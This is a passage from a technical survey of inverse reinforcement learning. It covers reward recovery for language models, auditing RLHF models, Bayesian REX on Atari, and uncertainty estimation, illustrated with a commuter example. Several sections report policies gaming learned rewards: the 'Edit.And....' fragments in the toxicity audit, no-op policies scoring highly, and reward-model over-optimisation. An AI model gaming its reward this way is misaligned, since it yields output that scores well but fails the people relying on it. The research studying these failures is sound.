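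The method needs only the example answers, so it takes little more computing time than fine-tuning. For the smallest model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning. For the largest, with 3 billion parameters, it took 1,355 milliseconds, compared with 1,031. Generating new text for each update would have more than doubled these times.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the two methods on summarisation, school mathematics and translation. The penalty improved the quality of the answers slightly and their variety more. In English-to-German translation, with 285 million examples, ordinary fine-tuning scored 32.3 BLEU on the test set, and the seven penalised versions between 33.7 and 35.7. Two further runs with $\lambda = 0$ scored 32.3 and 32.8, so the gain is probably not noise. The penalty also prevented the overfitting that ordinary fine-tuning showed on small sets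 of summaries.

GAIL was much harder to use. A language model can end an episode at any point, so if the discriminator's rewards are negative, the model can learn to stop immediately. With positive rewards, it often wrote up to the maximum length. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning objective helped, but GAIL remained very difficult to stabilise on one of the two model families.

Nobody knows the true reward behind a set of human summaries, so the researchers tested whether the total reward of a generated answer agreed with standard quality measures. For this test, they used a version of IQ-Learn that also trains on some of the model's own text.

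| Task and quality measure | Rank correlation, IQ-Learn | Rank correlation, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, word overlap | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics, correct answer (with calculator) | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The last column is the reward read from the logits of an ordinary fine-tuned model. It seems unrelated to quality, but the test pools answers to different prompts, so the arbitrary $V(x)$ may hide a relation between the log-probabilities and quality. Li and colleagues compare only answers to the same prompt, where $V(x)$ cancels. The correlation for mathematics is probably low for a different reason. Only the final number counts, while the reward adds up every token before it.

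### Classifiers trained on expert answers

Another approach trains a classifier to distinguish expert answers from the model's own and uses its output as a reward. In 2024, Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed a variant that compares the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. Because both sets of text come from nearly the same model, it should be harder for the classifier to rely on irrelevant differences in style. Their 2025 review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, covers this field.

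In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) present PARED, a method that limits the classifier's input to eight numbers describing each answer, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. The classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products, so its 44 weights can be inspected. They retrain the classifier as the policy changes.

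They used 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. Despite the paper's title, the author of these demonstrations was GPT-5.1, not a person. Another model judged how often each trained policy gave a better answer than the original 3-billion-parameter model, ignoring ties:

| Training method | Starting from the original model | Starting from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
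| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | – |
| Average of helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| DPO, preferring expert answers to the model's | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Without fine-tuning, PARED did no better than averaging the two scores, so the demonstrations added nothing measurable to the reward. After fine-tuning, PARED did 12 points better than averaging, because maximising the average undid some of what the model had learned. PARED's lead over DPO is less certain, since the confidence intervals overlap. With only 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning scored 57.9% and PARED 64.6%, which fits the earlier finding that rewards with few parameters need less data. But PARED's input scores come from a 27-billion-parameter model that has already learned a great deal about helpful answers.

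The classifier is also better at telling expert answers from the policy's answers than at choosing the best of several policy answers. In a separate test with a 20-billion-parameter model, it ranked an expert answer above a model answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When it picked the best of 16 answers from the model, the judge preferred its choice to a random one only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much.

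Two papers apply the same idea to reasoning, for tasks where no program can check the answer. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a policy writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a critic reasons about which answer is the policy's and which is the expert's. The policy and critic both learn by reinforcement learning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to infer a reward for the reasoning itself from experts' written solutions. These rewards measure resemblance to an expert, so a convincing solution with one wrong step may still score highly. Wiliński and colleagues therefore describe a method called VARL, which combines a discriminator with an automatic check where one exists.

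### Recovering a language model's training objective

The demonstrator can also be a language model. If a company has trained a model with RLHF and doesn't publish the reward, an auditor can try to infer it from the model's outputs. If the auditor can also sample from the model as it was before RLHF, this is easier than inferring a person's reward. When RLHF with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ has fully converged, the reward of each reply is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probabilities after and before training, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO is based on the same formula.

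If a model insulted the user in half of its replies to a prompt before training and in a tenth afterwards, the reward for a polite reply must exceed the reward for an insult by $\beta \ln 9$, or about $2.2\beta$. The outputs don't determine $\beta$, the constant for each prompt, how the reward divides among tokens, or the reward for replies that neither version ever writes.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested such an audit on models whose reward they knew. They trained two models of 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a linear reward on frozen features, using maximum margin rather than maximum likelihood to separate non-toxic from toxic text. The recovered rewards classified toxic sentences correctly 84% and 89% of the time. These figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not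 with the known reward, and the researchers had already specified toxicity as the target by pairing toxic with non-toxic text.

They also used the recovered rewards to train the original models again:

| Probability of toxic output | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| After RLHF with the known reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| After RLHF with the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

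The result for the larger model is weak evidence because even the known reward hardly reduced that model's toxicity. When the original RLHF had gone badly, the audit also failed. For the smaller model, the recovered reward classified text no better than chance, and training on it raised the probability of toxic output to 16.5%.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well, but some gave large penalties for toxic text and others gave large bonuses for non-toxic text. All eight describe one model trained on one known reward, so their differences show what the data left undetermined rather than differences in what people want. The researchers, however, see this variety as a strength that reflects the range of human preferences.

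In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) base their audit on the same formula. They mix one reply from the trained model with several from the earlier version and train a reward network to pick out the trained model's reply. The probability that a given reply came from the trained model is proportional to its probability under that model divided by its probability under the earlier version, so the constant for each prompt cancels. The recovered rewards correlated with the known ones at 0.89 or higher. Policies trained on the recovered rewards won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the audited models.

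A correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variation in the known reward unexplained. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards give the same policy, and argue that an auditor needs only one that explains the change in behaviour. They split their reward into interpretable features and look for ones unusually active in examples of reward hacking, such as needlessly long answers. This is enough to find faults that appear in the outputs. But if every insulting reply in the sample is also long, a reward for politeness and a reward for brevity explain the change equally well, and they would lead to different behaviour on prompts that call for a long, polite answer.

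Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, show that the choice among such rewards can matter. Using models with up to 8 billion parameters, they fitted a linear reward to pairs of replies from before and after RLHF. They computed an approximate posterior in five rounds, each with new data. On a test with a known helpfulness reward, the recovered reward picked the trained model's reply in about 73% of pairs. In the toxicity test, a model trained on the average reward from the first round learned to hack the reward by writing fragments such as "Edit.And....", which avoided toxic words. Training on the rewards from later rounds closely followed training on the known reward.

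The posterior narrowed with each round, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. However, their approximation treats the weights as independent, so it can be too narrow. If two features almost always occur together, the data determine only the sum of their weights, but the approximation still gives each weight a small spread.

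## What a single estimate hides

The toll and ferry weights of −1.10 and −1.79 fit the commuter's ten trips best, but many other weights fit them almost as well. The curvature of the log-likelihood measures how quickly the fit worsens away from the peak. Earlier we saw that this curvature is the number of trips times the covariance of the feature counts. Its inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated weights:

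$$\left(10\begin{pmatrix}0.21 & -0.18\\ -0.18 & 0.24\end{pmatrix}\right)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1.33 & 1.00\\ 1.00 & 1.17\end{pmatrix}.$$

The square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard errors of the two weights.

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll weight | −1.10 | 1.15 | −3.36 to 1.16 |
| Ferry weight | −1.79 | 1.08 | −3.91 to 0.33 |
| Toll minus ferry | 0.69 | 0.71 | −0.69 to 2.08 |

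All three ranges include zero, so ten trips are too few to show which feature the commuter dislikes more. If the commuter liked routes A and B equally, nine trips on those two routes would still split six to three, or more unevenly, about half the time.

The ranges are wide mainly because the commuter took route C only once. The toll weight is the log of the ratio of C trips to B trips, and the ferry weight is the log of the ratio of C trips to A trips. If one of the A trips had been on C instead, the toll weight would be −0.41 and the ferry weight −0.92. If the C trip had been on A, neither weight would have a finite estimate.

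An agent that receives only the two weights has none of this information. It takes A every time, because A has the highest total reward. It would do the same with weights estimated from 10,000 trips, which would reduce the standard error of the difference to only 0.02. Before buying the commuter a year's toll pass, it would have no reason to ask whether the commuter might prefer the ferry.

Standard errors also depend on the model being right. Adding the back road to the normaliser changes the toll weight to 0.85, with a standard error of 0.69. The two estimates differ by 1.95, which is more than either standard error. Separately, some ties remain however much data there is. The log-likelihood has no curvature in the direction of the parking weight, so that weight has no finite standard error.

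### Standard errors and neural networks

Economists routinely report standard errors for reward weights. Rawat and Rust explain that if the reward and transition probabilities depend smoothly on a few parameters, the usual large-sample theory of maximum likelihood applies.

This is much harder for a neural network reward. The curvature matrix for Google's 360 million parameters would have about $10^{17}$ entries. The curvature is also zero in some directions. For example, the weights of the tiny network from earlier can change together without changing any reward, so they have no finite standard errors, even though the rewards are exactly as uncertain as they were in the linear model.

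Standard errors are hard to compute even when the reward has few weights and the network approximates only the value function, because they depend on how the trained network would change if the reward weights changed. Rawat and Rust note that calculating this directly requires second derivatives for all the network's weights, which is usually infeasible. Refitting the network with slightly different reward weights is unreliable, because training may end at a different local optimum. They recommend a faster method that Nguyen proposed in 2025, based on equilibrium propagation.

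Two recent papers extend this statistical inference. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops debiased estimates of reward coefficients and policy values, under a normalisation that makes the reward unique. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs ellipsoidal confidence sets from the curvature of the loss, summed over several environments. A combination of weights remains undetermined only if the loss has no curvature in that direction in any of the environments. For the commuter, trips made after the train opens would provide the missing curvature for the parking weight.

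### Sampling rewards instead of choosing one

A posterior contains more information than a standard error, because it gives the probability of every reward and need not be symmetric. To sample from it, Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which in its basic form works like this:

1. Start with some reward.
2. Propose a small random change to it.
3. Solve the MDP for the proposed reward, and multiply the likelihood of the demonstrations by the prior.
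4. If this product is higher than for the current reward, accept the proposal. Otherwise, accept it with probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.
5. Record the current reward and return to step 2.

In the long run, the chain visits each region of rewards in proportion to that region's posterior probability. If the prior is flat and the chain is at the commuter's most likely weights, it would accept a proposal to change the toll weight from −1.10 to −1.60 with probability 76%, and a proposal to change it to +1 with probability 4%.

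With this prior, the posterior probability is 14% that the commuter prefers B to A and 12.5% that the commuter likes tolls. The posterior mean weights are −1.50 for tolls and −2.28 for ferries. Both are lower than the MLE because a single trip on C leaves large negative weights plausible.

Running the chain takes little compute for three routes but a lot for a video game, where step 3 means training a new agent. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one sample for an Atari game takes over ten hours of training on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take more than a century.

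Economists faced the same computational problem. According to Rawat and Rust, Imai and colleagues, and separately Norets, introduced MCMC for dynamic discrete choice models in 2009. Both showed that one can update the Q-values gradually as the chain runs, instead of solving for them again at every proposal.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) moves the random walk from rewards to Q-values. Calculating a reward from Q-values is much easier than the reverse, and it also gives gradients that can guide the proposals. The paper reports that this method scales better than Ramachandran and Amir's and presents it as the first MCMC method for Bayesian IRL in continuous state spaces.

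### Bayesian REX

Brown and colleagues avoided solving the MDP by using a different kind of data, ranked demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses these rankings with the Bradley–Terry likelihood, as T-REX does, but samples from the posterior instead of finding only the MLE.

The researchers first train a network to compress each game observation into 64 features. The network learns to reconstruct the image, identify the action between two frames, predict later features, estimate the time between frames, and predict which demonstration ranks higher. The researchers then freeze the network and sample only the weights $w$ of a final linear layer. A demonstration's total reward is $w \cdot \Phi_\tau$, where $\Phi_\tau$ is the sum of the features over the whole demonstration. They calculate this sum once for each of the 12 demonstrations, so evaluating a proposed $w$ takes 12 × 64 = 768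 multiplications, plus a comparison with the rankings. A laptop generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

The method gains speed by limiting the posterior to the last layer, so if the frozen features omit something that matters, every sampled reward omits it too. The researchers also fix the length of $w$ at 1 and set the rationality parameter $\beta$ to 1. A larger $\beta$ would give each ranking more weight and narrow the posterior, so the width of the posterior partly reflects this choice.

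The researchers compared the methods on small grid worlds, where standard Bayesian IRL is also feasible. They measured how much reward a policy lost by optimising each method's posterior mean. The table shows the average loss with 30 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian REX |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for Bayesian IRL, ranked random play for Bayesian REX | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Ranked random play for both | 3.158 | 0.006 |
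| Optimal for both | 0.006 | 0.034 |

In the second row, Bayesian IRL treats random play as nearly optimal, so it learns the wrong reward. In the third row, Bayesian REX has no rankings and has to assume that the demonstrations are better than random play. Rankings are also less informative in small numbers. With five demonstrations of the kind that suits each method, Bayesian IRL had a loss of 0.033 and Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.421.

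For Atari, the researchers used the same 12 demonstrations per game as T-REX and trained agents on either the posterior mean or the MAP reward:

| Game | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 390.7 | 393.1 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 487.7 | 135.0 | 586.8 |
| Seaquest | 734.7 | 606.0 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,032.5 |

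Bayesian REX's mean reward did better than T-REX on three of the five games. This doesn't show that the posterior helped, because Bayesian REX also used different features and gave its agents the raw reward, whereas T-REX first maps the reward to a fixed range.

An earlier version of Bayesian REX gave different results. In Brown and Niekum (2019), *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, the features came from T-REX's ranking task alone, and the MAP reward did better than the mean on four of the five games. On Beam Rider it scored 1,842.6, less than a third of the later version's score. The choice of features therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between the mean and the MAP reward.

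Another reason a posterior may not change an agent's behaviour is that a policy's value is linear in the reward. The policy's average value over the posterior therefore equals its value under the posterior mean, so an agent that maximises expected value needs only that mean. The rest of the posterior becomes useful if the agent tries to avoid bad outcomes or can ask for more information.

### A policy that does nothing

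To evaluate a policy, Brown and colleagues play 100 games with it, average the feature sums, and multiply the result by each sampled $w$. This gives a distribution of predicted values without further training. They report its mean and its 5th percentile, the level that the policy's predicted value exceeds under 95% of the sampled rewards.

For Beam Rider, they compared four increasingly skilled policies, A to D, with a "no-op" policy that never presses a button:

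| Policy | Predicted mean | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| No-op | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

Doing nothing looks like the best policy if we compare only the means. A no-op game lasts until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps, while policy D's games last about 3,000. The no-op policy earns a mean reward of only 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for D, but it does so for far longer. The long game also multiplies any uncertainty about the reward for an idle frame, which is why the 5th percentile is so low.

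On Breakout, the 5th percentile was less helpful. The researchers included the policy trained on the MAP reward, which scored about 400, and a no-op policy that never released the ball. They then added one trajectory from each to the rankings, placing the MAP policy's trajectory above all the original demonstrations and the no-op policy's below them, and sampled again.

| Policy | True score | Mean before | 5th percentile before | Mean after | 5th percentile after |
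|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| MAP | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| No-op | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

At first the best policy looked the riskiest. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained little evidence about what happens when a player reaches the upper rows of bricks. Someone choosing by the 5th percentile would have picked policy D, which scores about a tenth as much as the best policy. The two extra trajectories corrected both errors, but someone had to know how to rank them.

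On Seaquest, the 5th percentile gave no warning about the no-op policy, which had a predicted mean of 2,471.6 and a 5th percentile of 842.5, compared with 55.8 and 25.3 for policy D. Almost all the sampled rewards shared the same error, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. Adding one ranked no-op trajectory lowered the no-op policy's 5th percentile to −578.2.

A policy trained on one reward from the posterior can also exploit errors that the other samples share. In a test on the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, a policy trained on the MAP reward scored 649.4 points, while one trained on the true score earned 2,135.2. Yet the 5th percentile of return under the posterior was higher for the MAP policy (38.1) than for the policy trained on the true score (19.5).

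### Choosing a policy for its worst case

Brown and colleagues use the 5th percentile to rank finished policies. A more cautious agent could choose its policy by maximising that percentile directly:

$$\max_\pi \; \text{5th percentile of } w \cdot \Phi_\pi \text{ over the posterior}.$$

Brown and Niekum note that earlier methods for finding robust policies over a distribution of rewards had to solve an MDP repeatedly, which restricted them to small problems. They suggest an evolutionary search that keeps the policies with the highest lower bounds, but leave it for future work.

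"Worst case" also needs a careful definition. Suppose the agent can send the commuter by route A, which has a toll and the parking charge, or by the train, which has neither. The ten trips contain no information about the parking weight, so its posterior equals its prior, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. For simplicity, we fix the toll weight at −1.10.

| | Route A | Train |
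|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile of total reward | −6.0 | 0 |
| 5th percentile of reward compared with route A | 0 | −3.8 |

The train is the cautious choice by total reward, because its total doesn't depend on the parking weight. Route A is the cautious choice when reward is measured relative to what the commuter usually does, because the commuter may have a reason to want the parking. Both rules use the same posterior and percentile, and the posterior doesn't determine which baseline to use. The second rule seems better here, since the trips are evidence that the commuter finds route A acceptable.

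### Variational methods

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and finds the member closest to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to IRL in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their method, AVRIL, trains a network that outputs a distribution $q$ over the reward of each action, and a second network for the Q-values. For each recorded step, it maximises

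$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \text{KL}\big(q(r \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(r)\big) + \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a') \mid s,a\big).$$

The first term fits the demonstrator's actions with a softmax over the Q-values. The second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior $p$. The third makes the reward implied by the Q-values probable under $q$. AVRIL never solves an MDP and can train on recordings alone. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies the same approach to language models.

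*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduces the rival method QVIRL, criticises AVRIL's posterior. Even on a simple grid world, it doesn't seem to follow the true posterior well. Its width is so sensitive to $\lambda$ that, outside a narrow range of values, the posterior either collapses almost to a point or reverts to the prior. The AVRIL paper gives no guidance on choosing $\lambda$. AVRIL also provides no uncertainty about the Q-values, which makes it hard to derive a risk-averse policy. QVIRL provides this uncertainty with a similar amount of computation, and its developers report that its posterior closely matches the one from MCMC.

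A simple family of distributions can distort the uncertainty even when the optimisation works perfectly. One common choice, which *The Alignment Auditor* used for its approximate posterior, treats the weights as independent. The commuter's toll and ferry weights have a correlation of 0.80, because both depend on the single trip on C. If we approximate their joint distribution with independent normals in the usual way, their standard errors fall from 1.15 and 1.08 to 0.69 and 0.65, which understates the uncertainty in each weight. The standard error of their difference rises from 0.71 to 0.94, so the same approximation overstates how uncertain the difference is.

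### Ensembles and dropout

Another approach is to train several reward networks and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. The meaning of this disagreement depends on how the networks differ. If several linear models start from different weights and train on the same ten trips, they all reach the same toll and ferry weights, because the likelihood has a single peak. Their disagreement on those two weights would be zero, although the standard errors are above 1. But each model would keep its own starting value for the parking weight, and these differing values would show that the trips don't determine it.

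Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a random resample of the trips, also captures the uncertainty from having few trips. It works poorly with so little data because about 35% of resamples would contain no trip on C, and those members would have no finite weights.

Dropout needs only one network. It randomly switches off units or weights for each prediction and uses the variation between predictions as a measure of uncertainty. If the reward is a single weight and dropout removes it half the time, the prediction varies between zero and the full weight, whether that weight was estimated from ten trips or ten thousand. Brown and colleagues cite a similar objection by Osband, who showed that the distribution dropout produces does not necessarily narrow with more data.

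They tested both methods on the five Atari games. The ensemble was five T-REX networks trained from different starting weights on different samples of clips. It gave good predictions on two games. On a third, its mean predictions were accurate, but its lower bound for the skilled policy D was far below its lower bound for the beginner A. On the other two, it sometimes failed to produce meaningful predictions. Dropout correctly flagged the no-op policy as risky on Beam Rider and Space Invaders, but often failed to do so on the other three games. However, agents trained on the dropout reward did much better on Beam Rider than agents trained with Bayesian REX.

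For language models, the evidence on ensembles is also mixed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested five-member ensembles against a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done with single proxies. It scored each response by the lowest reward in the ensemble, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. These scores almost eliminated over-optimisation with best-of-$n$ and reduced it with reinforcement learning, where adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

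*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles generalised better when each member was pretrained separately than when the members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Both kinds did better than single reward models, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because sometimes all the members made similar errors. If every member gives long answers too much reward, taking the lowest score doesn't help, just as the 5th percentile didn't help on Seaquest.

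### The case for a single estimate

A point estimate takes much less computation than a full posterior, and the posterior's extra information would often change little. For the commuter, choosing A is wrong with probability 14%, but when B is better, it is usually only slightly better. Averaged over the posterior, knowing the commuter's true weights would improve each trip by only about 0.05. For the choice between A and the train, the average improvement would be 0.73, because the parking weight could be large in either direction. Uncertainty is worth measuring when it could change an important decision, but for many imitation tasks in a familiar environment it doesn't.

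Maximum likelihood is also easier to compute reliably. Rawat and Rust list convex optimisation and a unique solution among the advantages of maximum causal entropy over Bayesian IRL. Convexity requires a linear reward, though, and even then the solution may not be unique, as the parking weight shows. Some researchers who start from a Bayesian model also choose a single estimate for convenience. Wei and colleagues compute only the MAP estimate, though they say that standard methods could approximate their full posterior.

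The strongest objection to a posterior is that it needs a prior, and even a flat prior is not neutral. The earlier 12.5% probability that the commuter likes tolls came from a prior that is flat over the weights. A prior that is flat over the probabilities of the three routes gives 19%. The MLE of the toll weight is −1.10 in both cases. A prior over network weights is even harder to justify, because nobody has direct beliefs about those weights.

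In practice, few neural network rewards are learned without a prior. Wulfmeier and colleagues used weight decay, and Barnes and colleagues penalised the size of the 360 million parameters in Google's reward model. Their point estimates depend on these choices just as a posterior would, but don't show how much of the reward comes from the data and how much from the penalty.
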